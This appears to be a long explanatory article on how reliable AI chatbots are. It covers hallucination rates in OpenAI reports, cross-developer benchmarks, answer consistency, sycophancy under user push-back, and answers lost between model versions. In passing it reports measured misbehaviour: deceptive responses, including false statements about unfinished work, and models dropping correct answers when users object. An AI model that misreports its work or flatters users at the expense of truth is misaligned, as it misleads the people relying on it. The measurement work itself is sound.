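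GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 with search on and better with search off. A general decline in factual knowledge would not produce that combination. GPT-5.1 might have used its search results less carefully, or the rise from 7.3 to 8.8 percent might be chance. If OpenAI had graded separate samples of prompts for the two models, it would have needed roughly 2,500 responses from each for that rise to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Lyubimova mentions "thousands of prompts", so the sample may have been about large enough.

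Some other evidence also suggests that GPT-5.1 was less reliable than GPT-5. In real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI classified 7.7 percent of GPT-5.1's responses as deceptive, compared with 1.6 percent of GPT-5.2's and slightly more than 1.6 percent of GPT-5's. This category includes fabricated facts and citations, and answers that are more confident than the model's reasoning. But it also includes false statements about tools and unfinished work, so the rise may have had little to do with factual accuracy.

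The table is more useful for showing the risk of comparing results from different reports. In August 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 4.5 percent of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8 percent of responses. In December, on measures with the same descriptions, its rates were 1.1 and 7.3 percent. No plausible change in the model would cut one rate by three quarters and raise the other by half, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims. Comparing GPT-5's 4.8 percent from August with GPT-5.2's 5.8 percent from December would suggest that ChatGPT had become less accurate, but the side-by-side test found the opposite.

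### Why the percentage reductions cannot be multiplied

During 2026, OpenAI mostly reported relative improvements. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) introduced an update to the fast model that most ChatGPT users get. OpenAI released the reasoning model GPT-5.4 two days later. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations, but OpenAI gave two figures in the launch announcement. Peters gives the figures for the next fast model in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. OpenAI reported on GPT-5.6 Sol twice, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and in *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update.

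| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported drop in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | "prior models" | High-stakes, with web | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | "prior models" | Flagged by users, with web | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Flagged by users | 33% (claims), 18% (responses) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% (claims) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% (claims) |
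| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | "slightly fewer" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three sets | Roughly 60% |

The August report used three sets of prompts. High-stakes prompts ask about medicine, law or finance. Flagged prompts come from conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. The third set represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on high-stakes prompts and about 30 percent fewer on the other two sets.

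If the effects of the three updates to the fast model could simply be multiplied, about 14 percent of the original errors on high-stakes prompts would remain (0.732 × 0.475 × 0.40). That would be an 86 percent reduction between March and August 2026 for Plus and Pro subscribers, who got GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-5.5 Instant.

That calculation is valid only if the three tests measured the same thing on the same prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant would need to have the same error rate in both comparisons, but the two sets of figures for the reasoning version of GPT-5 show that a model's error rate can differ widely between tests. The tests also used different units. On the same prompts, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33 percent less likely to be false, but its responses were only 18 percent less likely to contain an error. A response that goes from three errors to two still counts as a response with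 an error.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better than GPT-5.5, and the August version was 60 percent better than GPT-5.5 Instant. These results can both be true because the August version was a different model with the same name, and it was compared with the fast default model rather than the flagship. On release day, OpenAI gave the August version to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, while its coding tool Codex still ran on the July one.

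OpenAI also picks test prompts that are hard for its existing models, which can make improvements look larger than they are. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 ordinary answers, and 20 of them are of a kind covered by this spring's test. An update halves those 20 and changes nothing else, leaving 90 errors. The summer test focuses on another 20, and the next update halves those, leaving 80. OpenAI could truthfully report a 50 percent reduction each time. A reader who compounded the two figures would infer a 75 percent drop, but ordinary users would have seen a drop of 20 percent.

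Choosing prompts that an old model got wrong also makes a new model look better by comparison. If two models each get a tenth of all questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, then on a set made up only of the first model's errors, the first is always wrong and the second is wrong about a tenth of the time. OpenAI's tests are fairer than this because it runs both models afresh and takes prompts from the failures of several earlier models. But the bias still affects one of the July results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly less likely than GPT-5.5 to repeat the specific error a user had flagged. A model can stop repeating an old error by making a new one, and Sol's overall error rate on those prompts was only slightly lower.

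OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompt sets do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use. Another test in the July report comes closer. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used a model to label the results. Compared with GPT-5.5, concealed uncertainty fell by 10 percent and false statements about completed work fell by about 30 percent. Fabricated facts seem to have increased, but OpenAI did not list this among the changes it considered significant. It described the rate as very low and the labelling of that category as less precise.

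### AA-Omniscience at the end of 2026

AA-Omniscience tests models from different developers on the same closed-book questions. When Jackson and colleagues published the first version in November 2025, the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of only 4.8. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on v1.1, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. Because v1.1 is harder for most models, comparing the two net scores probably understates the progress.

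Subtracting Fable 5.2's net score from its accuracy shows that it answered 79 − 67 = 12 percent of questions wrongly. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21 percent, which includes those 12 percent and another 9 percent on which it abstained or was partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57 percent. Because the published accuracy and net score are rounded, the true rate could be between 51 and 63 percent.

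Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, near 4 percent, but their accuracy must be well below Fable's. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4 percent, that means an accuracy of at most about 66 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent on the older version of the test, according to the newsletter karozieminski. That accuracy was the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded at the time. In the table, "calc." marks figures calculated from the published ones.

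| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% (calc.) | 86% | 20 (calc.) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% (calc.) | 57% (calc.) | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | v1.1 | 66% at most (calc.) | 1–4% (calc.) | 4% | 64 at most |

No OpenAI model was in the top three on v1.1 for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate. So GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and any other OpenAI model on the list scored at most 77 percent for accuracy and 64 for net score.

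Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models suit different users. Suppose one of the Gemini models got 50 percent of questions right and 2 percent wrong, which would fit its published rate. Fable would then give 29 more right answers per 100 questions, but also 10 more wrong ones. Gemini would be the better choice only for someone, perhaps a court clerk, who considers a wrong answer at least about three times as bad as a right answer is good. If Gemini got 66 percent right, that threshold would fall to about 1.3 times.

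### What each developer has improved

Anthropic's models have improved most clearly in knowledge. In the SimpleQA experiment that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models, at 37 percent. By December, Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. These results don't show a similar improvement in abstaining. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA comes to about 48 percent, compared with Fable's 57 percent on AA-Omniscience, but the two tests differ too much to say that Claude has become worse at abstaining. The questions that a more knowledgeable model can't answer are also harder, and more of them involve half-familiar names, which models are prone to guess about.

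Google's models changed in the opposite direction. In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, and its hallucination rate works out at about 97 percent. Gemini 4's rate is about 4 percent, a very large fall even between different tests. Some of the fall may be due to AA-Omniscience's instructions, which encourage models to abstain rather than guess. But Gemini 3 Pro still guessed too much when Kalai and colleagues explicitly stated the penalty for errors, so the instructions are unlikely to explain most of it. It is less clear whether Gemini 4 also answers more questions correctly than Gemini 3, because its published hallucination rate sets only an upper limit on its accuracy.

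OpenAI's models have improved unevenly at abstaining. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it could not complete a task. When OpenAI disabled the search tool, 11 percent of the reasoning version's responses were deceptive, compared with 61 percent of o3's. When it removed the images from questions about charts, the figures were 9 and 87 percent. GPT-5 improved less on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that have no proper answer or leave out essential information. It recognised 53 percent of the cases where it should abstain, compared with 44 percent for o3.

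GPT-5.2 then reversed some of this improvement. On questions with missing images, it failed 54 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5.1, and its failure rate rose to 89 percent when the prompt demanded a strict format such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI explained that the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. Asking a chatbot for "just the year" may cause the same problem, because that format rules out "I don't know" as an answer. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86 percent also suggests that OpenAI's flagship model still usually guessed when it lacked an answer.

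The evidence that models make fewer errors in ordinary use is strongest for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 made far fewer major errors than o3 and GPT-4o on representative ChatGPT prompts, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 when OpenAI tested them side by side. The 2026 results come from harder prompts, but nearly all of them also show improvement. Scores on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience aren't enough to show the same for Claude or Gemini, because closed-book tests can miss most of a drop in errors in ordinary use. For example, between o3 and GPT-5 with reasoning, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 13 percent, while ChatGPT responses with a major error fell by 78 percent.

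## Does the same model give the same answer twice?

A benchmark that asks each question once records only one of the answers a model might have given. The same version of a model can answer differently when someone repeats the question, rewords it, asks it in another language or objects to the first reply. Often only the wording of the answer changes, which is harmless, but if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

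### Why repetition changes answers

Most of the variation between repeated answers comes from sampling, the chance step in which software picks each token. The temperature setting, T, reshapes the model's probabilities before the pick:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 1952 a probability of 60 percent and 1963 a probability of 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become 69 and 31 percent, and at 2 they become 55 and 45 percent. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every user gets 1952. If the model had favoured 1963, every user would get that instead, so a low temperature makes answers more consistent but not more accurate.

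Answers can still differ at a temperature of zero because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model's scores come from billions of such sums. Companies process users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

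*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that each began by giving GPT-4.1-nano nearly 3,000 multiple-choice maths problems at temperature zero. The experiments differed only in what came after the first answer, yet the first answers were right 30.3, 31.6 and 31.5 percent of the time. If all three used the same problems, at least about 40 answers must have changed between right and wrong from one experiment to another.

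### Same fact or a different one?

Researchers check for entailment to tell whether two answers differ in fact or only in phrasing. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two answers have the same meaning when each entails the other.

| First answer | Second answer | Entailment | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1952." | "Its opening year was 1952." | Both ways | Phrasing |
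| "It opened in 1952." | "It opened in the 1950s." | First to second only | Precision |
| "It opened in 1952." | "It opened in 1963." | None, and they conflict | The fact |
| "It opened in 1952." | "Marta Ellingsen directs it." | None, but both can be true | Which fact the model chose |

A small language model trained to test entailment can score thousands of pairs of answers. The main alternative turns each answer into a vector and measures how closely the vectors align. That works well for comparing topic and tone, but it can score "It opened in 1952" and "It opened in 1963" as very similar even though the dates differ. The entailment test is also part of semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulations.

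### Ten answers to each of 270 prompts

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) used entailment to measure how much chatbots' advice varies. From a large collection of real conversations, they chose 270 prompts asking for advice or information about digital security and privacy. They sent each prompt ten times to each of five models at default settings, which included web search for the three commercial models.

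The replies were long, so comparing them whole would have mixed the advice with the small talk. Instead, the researchers drew up a checklist for each prompt of what a correct response should cover. Grader models picked out the sentences relevant to each item, and an entailment model compared these sentences for all 45 pairs of the ten replies. A prompt counted as consistently answered if its average score was above 0.5. The graders also scored quality from 1 to 10, and the last column below shows how many prompts averaged 7 or more.

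| Model | Consistently answered | Good average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 77% |

The threshold is lenient. Suppose seven of the ten replies say one thing and three say the opposite, with agreeing pairs scoring 1 and conflicting pairs 0. Then 24 of the 45 pairs agree, the average is 0.53, and the prompt counts as consistently answered even though three users in ten would get the opposite advice. But a prompt can also fall below the threshold merely because some replies go into more detail. The percentages are fair for comparing the models, but they don't give the chance that two users will get conflicting answers.

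Kim, Wu and colleagues give an example in which a user assumed that a website was safe because its address began with HTTPS. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered that it might not be. One reply described HTTPS as guaranteeing both an encrypted connection and a certificate showing that the site controls its domain name. The other described encryption as the only guarantee. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. They contradict each other on a supporting detail, but either would have discouraged the user from treating HTTPS as proof that the site was safe.

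An answer can do harm by leaving out a detail, even if everything in it is true. When the prompt asked for the recommended file permissions in Linux, two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same defaults, but only one added stricter settings for private data. A user who got the shorter reply might leave private files readable by everyone with an account on the computer.

### Why agreement is not proof

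Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but gave the worst answers. One answer included the false claim that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically.

Suppose the Tarnholt institute opened in 1952, and a tester asks two models for the year ten times each. The first answers 1911 every time, so all 45 pairs of its answers agree, but all ten answers are wrong. The second answers 1952 six times and a different wrong year each of the other four times. Only 15 of its 45 pairs agree, but its most common answer is right. A consistency score would rank the first model far above the second.

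### The same question in other words

Tests of whether rewording changes a model's answer go back to ParaRel, a data set that Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It has 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 kinds of fact, so a tester can compare how a model completes "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The score is how often two patterns for the same fact get the same completion, whether or not it is right. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words and came before today's chatbots, and found poor consistency in all of them, with large differences between kinds of fact.

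He and colleagues tested later models by rewording questions and challenging the models' answers at the same time. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each question, then sent these one after another in the same conversation, each introduced by a phrase such as "Think again". On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.6 to 86.1 percent at its lowest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on maths problems fell from 81.6 to 72.5 percent. These drops can't be attributed to the new wording alone, because every version came with a hint that the previous answer was wrong.

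A comparison on Gemini 1.5 Flash suggests that hinting that an answer is wrong lowers accuracy more than rewording the question does. The researchers estimated that repeated challenges alone would eventually lower the model's accuracy on the maths problems by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points when each challenge came with a reworded question. Restating the problem may prompt the model to solve it again instead of just reacting to the doubt.

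A paraphrase test is fair only if the new wording adds no false premise, such as the Tarnholt merger, and doesn't reverse the question. The reversal curse could make the model fail a reversed question every time.

### Who asks

Many chatbots have information about their users, either from what users say about themselves or from saved details. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, tested whether this information affects the facts that users get. They invented 100 personas, modelled on the US population, with details such as age, sex, education and occupation. They added each persona's description to prompts asking for five facts on each of 15 political and social topics, including gun control, vaccine safety and the trade deficit. The main experiment, in November 2025, covered 25 models.

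Each model's score was the average similarity of its answers to different personas, measured with vectors instead of entailment. Grok 4 came first with 0.91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro last with 0.67, where 1 would mean that the vectors pointed in the same direction. Newer or larger models were not reliably more consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.87) scored higher than the newer and larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.83), and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.87) scored far higher than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models weren't reliably less consistent either, since the newest models from xAI and OpenAI were among the top three.

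Sampling alone would make answers to different people vary somewhat, even if the persona had no effect. As a control, Banyas and colleagues asked each of the 25 models about the health effects of genetically modified food 100 times with a single persona. Twenty models gave less similar answers across personas than in this control, which is unlikely to be chance. When the researchers compared only the names of people, organisations and places in the answers, 14 models showed this difference, about as many as expected by chance. The control is also limited because it used only one topic and one persona. Answers about modified food were more alike than average in the main experiment too, so if the comparison drew on all 15 topics, part of the gap may come from the choice of topic.

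These scores mostly measure which facts a model selects. Answers about housing costs were the least similar, but there are hundreds of facts on that topic, so two people can get different lists that don't contradict each other. A changed year in an answer would also barely affect the scores.

Which facts a model selects can still matter. When asked whether the US border with Mexico is secure, Qwen3-Max opened with border enforcement for a group of personas with an average age of 39 and with geography for a group with an average age of 21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave personas under 21 a simpler explanation that compared border documents to a library card. Simplifying the explanation looks like good teaching, but opening with different topics could leave two users with different impressions of a political issue.

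### And in what language

The language of a question can affect whether the answer is right. For a report released in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London tested models on climate science in 13 languages. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), average accuracy was 88.6 percent in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese. It was 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili. The report covered 33 models, but only five were tested in every language, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026).

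Averages like these give only a range for how often the language changes whether an answer is right. If the questions were the same in English and Swahili, the models must have answered at least 10 in 100 correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. The figure could be as high as 33 if the errors in the two languages never fell on the same question. Comparing the answers question by question would give the exact figure. Either way, the same models give nearly twice as many wrong answers in Swahili as in English.

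### When the user objects

When a user objects to an answer, the objection becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the second answer comes from a different input than the first. But an objection like "I don't think that's right" contains no evidence, so it shouldn't make the model change a correct answer. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth.

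In maths experiments by He and colleagues, each model answered a problem and then received the same short challenge nine times in a row. When the challenge was "You are wrong", Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 41.0 to as low as 29.1 percent, and GPT-4.1-nano's from 31.5 to as low as 19.1 percent. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about 5 points. When the researchers repeated 500 of the problems nine times without any challenge, Gemini's accuracy moved by less than 3 points, so most of the loss came from the challenges.

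They described the process with two probabilities. At each challenge, a right answer turns wrong with probability a, and a wrong answer turns right with probability b. However accurate the model is at first, its accuracy then drifts towards

long-run accuracy = b / (a + b)

If each challenge turns 5 percent of right answers wrong (a) and 10 percent of wrong answers right (b), a model that starts at 80 percent falls to 78 percent after one challenge and eventually to 67 percent. The formula also helps explain why GPT-4.1-nano gained roughly 2 points under pressure on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. It started with only about 10 percent right, so it had few right answers to lose, and switching between options at random sometimes landed on the correct one. Accuracy can therefore change little even when many answers change.

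Changing an answer is good when the first one was wrong. Researchers at the University of Arizona held long conversations with seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that four of them, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. But users could also mislead the models by repeating false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to end up affirming them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, and all seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. This fits the idea that a model holds on better to facts it has seen often, and suggests that models are more easily misled about small institutions.

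Some of the models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, which the researchers call "reverberation". The answer a user was left with would then depend on when the conversation stopped. The researchers ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable, but mainly because it often replied sarcastically and they couldn't reliably interpret those replies.

More recently, researchers for the UNESCO and UCL report challenged 15 models on climate questions the models had answered correctly, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

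The 80 percent figure is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the correct answers. Eighty percent of the 31- to 35-point drop is 25 to 28 points, so a first objection overturned roughly a quarter of the answers. That is far more than the 5 points GPT-4o lost on MMLU when it was told "You are wrong". Part of the difference comes from the test design, because a test that starts with only correct answers gives the model no wrong ones to fix, so no corrections offset the losses.

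The report doesn't show which chatbots resist pressure best. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results for individual ones. Illingworth put three false climate claims to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations with the same kinds of pressure, and only ChatGPT gave way. There were too few conversations to rank the three, but the result suggests that current products differ.

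Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check an answer, because if the model changes its answer, the user can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake or just responding to the user's apparent doubt. Asking again in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer, at least removes that influence.

### How much noise is in one run?

A single try is weak evidence of how stable an answer is. If a model gets a question wrong one time in ten, one try will miss the problem 90 percent of the time, and ten tries will miss it 35 percent of the time. Even if ten tries give identical answers, the model could still answer differently as often as about one time in four, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

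A score over many questions is much steadier. Take a test of 1,000 questions on which a model always gets 400 right and always gets 400 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 200. Its average accuracy is 50 percent. If p is the chance of a right answer to each question, the typical variation (one standard deviation) in the number of right answers from run to run is

√(sum of p × (1 − p) over all questions)

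Only the 200 unstable questions contribute to the sum, and the result is about 7 answers, or 0.7 percentage points. Averaging four runs would halve that, but it wouldn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of questions. That variation is larger here, since another 1,000 questions of the same kind would typically shift the model's average accuracy by 1.4 points. With a fixed budget, a tester will usually get a better estimate of overall accuracy by adding questions before adding runs.

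Anyone who wants to know which answers changed needs repeated runs. In this example, two runs of the same version will usually have overall scores within a point or two of each other, but on average 50 questions will go from right to wrong between them and another 50 from wrong to right. Someone who tested a model once before an update and once after it would count about 50 lost answers even if the update had changed nothing.

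## Does a new version keep the answers the old one got right?

A new version of a model usually gets more questions right than the old one, but it can still miss some that the old one got right. Each of these is a negative flip, and

negative flip rate = negative flips / questions the old version answered correctly

Suppose the old version gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the new version gets 760.

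| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The new version corrected 130 of the old version's errors but missed 70 questions the old one got right. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points, and the negative flip rate is 10 percent, or 70 of the old version's 700 correct answers. The two accuracy scores alone fit any rate from 0 to 34 percent, because anywhere from none to all of the new version's 240 errors could have been on questions the old version got right.

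Abstentions should be counted separately from wrong answers. If the new version answered "I don't know" to 30 of the 70 questions, only the other 40 would be negative flips, and the rate would be 5.7 percent. Users would still have lost 70 correct answers, but in 30 cases they would get no answer rather than a false one.

The idea comes from image recognition, where Sijie Yan and colleagues looked in 2021 for ways to train new classifiers without losing answers the old ones got right. Yuqing Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language software that same year.

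### How many lost answers are noise?

The same version can answer a question differently from one run to the next, so comparing one run of each version can show flips that no update caused. Suppose both versions answer each of 1,000 questions correctly with probability 0.9. The old version gets about 900 right. The new version then gets about 90 of those 900 wrong, an apparent negative flip rate of 10 percent, although the model hasn't changed. It also gets about 90 of the other 100 right, so accuracy stays at 90 percent. A 10 percent flip rate measured from one run of each version could therefore be real damage, noise or a mixture.

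Repeated runs help distinguish real losses from chance variation. If a tester asks each question ten times per version and counts only drops of at least four correct answers, the unchanged model will show about 5 false losses per 1,000 questions, compared with 90 when each question is asked once per version. The same rule would catch about 61 percent of the questions on which the chance of a right answer had fallen from 90 to 50 percent. Smaller drops take more runs to detect, and a tester needs about 60 runs of each version to detect a fall from 90 to 70 percent on a single question four times out of five.

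Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied a method from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, which tests whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error would explain. Here the "patient" is a question:

index = (new share of correct answers − old share) / standard error of the difference

Cacioli asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, repeating each question ten times. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. The last two columns show shares of all 2,000 questions.

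| Update | Accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 37.0% → 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 → Qwen 3 | 44.9% → 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Each update worsened the answers to nearly as many questions as it improved. (Cacioli also gives higher counts for Llama, but they are inconsistent with the paper's total.) Losses also differed by subject. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects but got worse in law, so someone who upgraded for legal questions because of the higher overall score would have got worse results.

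The threshold for a reliable change is probably too low. Cacioli used one standard error for every question in a pair, and the many questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong lower that figure. As a result, a Llama question counts as changed if it gains or loses two correct answers out of ten. But when a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers from the same version will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. Cacioli reports that adjusting the error for difficulty produced even more reliable changes, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Luck can't explain the large shifts, though. Half of the Qwen questions that changed moved by nine or more answers out of ten.

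Setting the temperature to zero does not make single answers a reliable test of what changed. Cacioli compared the Llama results with single answers at temperature zero, which flagged 329 questions as changed. Repeated sampling found no reliable change in 83 of them, or 25 percent. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42 percent. At temperature zero, a model's answer may change from right to wrong when the probability of the right answer slips from 51 to 49 percent. If the probability falls from 95 to 55 percent, the model still gives the right answer, though at ordinary settings it would now be wrong nearly half the time.

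### Five updates, six tests

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports the widest set of flip rates. It compares old and new versions of models from four open families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters and released between late 2023 and spring 2025. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero. The tests covered academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro and GPQA, both multiple-choice), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

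| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

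Accuracy rose in all of these comparisons except Llama's on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 0.6 points. But a new version can be more accurate overall and still lose answers the old one got right. The new Mistral model wrongly answered 248 of the 449 MATH problems that its predecessor had solved, even though its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

MMLU-Pro is the test closest to factual questions. On it, all five updates lost between 24 and 30 percent of the answers the old model got right, even Gemma's, which raised accuracy by 14 points. For example, Qwen 2.5 agreed with the answer key that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The GPQA rates are weaker evidence of lost knowledge because the old models scored only a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing. If an old model guessed correctly and the new one also guesses, the new one has a three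 in four chance of being wrong.

Sheng and Lu's single answers at temperature zero are open to Cacioli's criticism, but both studies measured two of the same updates. Sheng and Lu found flips on 9.2 percent of all MMLU-Pro questions for Llama 3 to 3.1 and 12.2 percent for Qwen 2.5 to 3. Cacioli's repeated runs gave 10.3 and 12.7 percent. A single run may therefore estimate the overall rate fairly well, even though many of the questions it identifies as flips are the wrong ones.

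Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict flips from signals available while a model answers. On MMLU-Pro, the best signal was the new model's confidence. Among questions the old model had got right, the new model was less confident on a random flip than on a random kept answer 82 to 85 percent of the time. The old model's confidence was nearly as good a signal, so it had already been unsure of many of the answers that were lost. But this works only for someone who already knows which of the old answers were right. Across all questions, the new model was less confident on a random flip than on a random other question only 59 to 63 percent of the time, since it also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

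On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer helped more. No signal was best on every task. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model, in three cases picked after the fact. This also loses the new model's corrections, so only one case showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval.

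A developer can instead use training to try to prevent flips. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues trained a "compatibility adapter", an add-on meant to keep a new version consistent with its predecessor. It reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent, according to Cacioli. With that reduction, at least 42 of the 70 flips in the opening example would remain.

These rates may not apply to the models most people use. All the models tested were small, and none wrote out its reasoning on the multiple-choice questions. Choosing from a list is also easier than recalling a name or a date. Larger models may lose fewer facts, but these experiments didn't test that.

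### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent. Many users who felt that ChatGPT had got worse took GPT-4's decline as proof.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the models' behavior had changed but that there was no evidence of a loss of capability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". This change would look like a collapse in accuracy on a test of only primes.

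Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, and the 84 and 51 percent figures come from the resulting balanced set. The March version did better on this set, which seems to contradict the reply, but the choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half were even, and the March version could rule those out in its first step. The June version skipped the steps, although the prompt asked for them, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. So both versions were bad at the actual divisions, but the March version still wrote out the easy checks.

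The programming results support the reply more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70 percent of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52 percent of the March ones.

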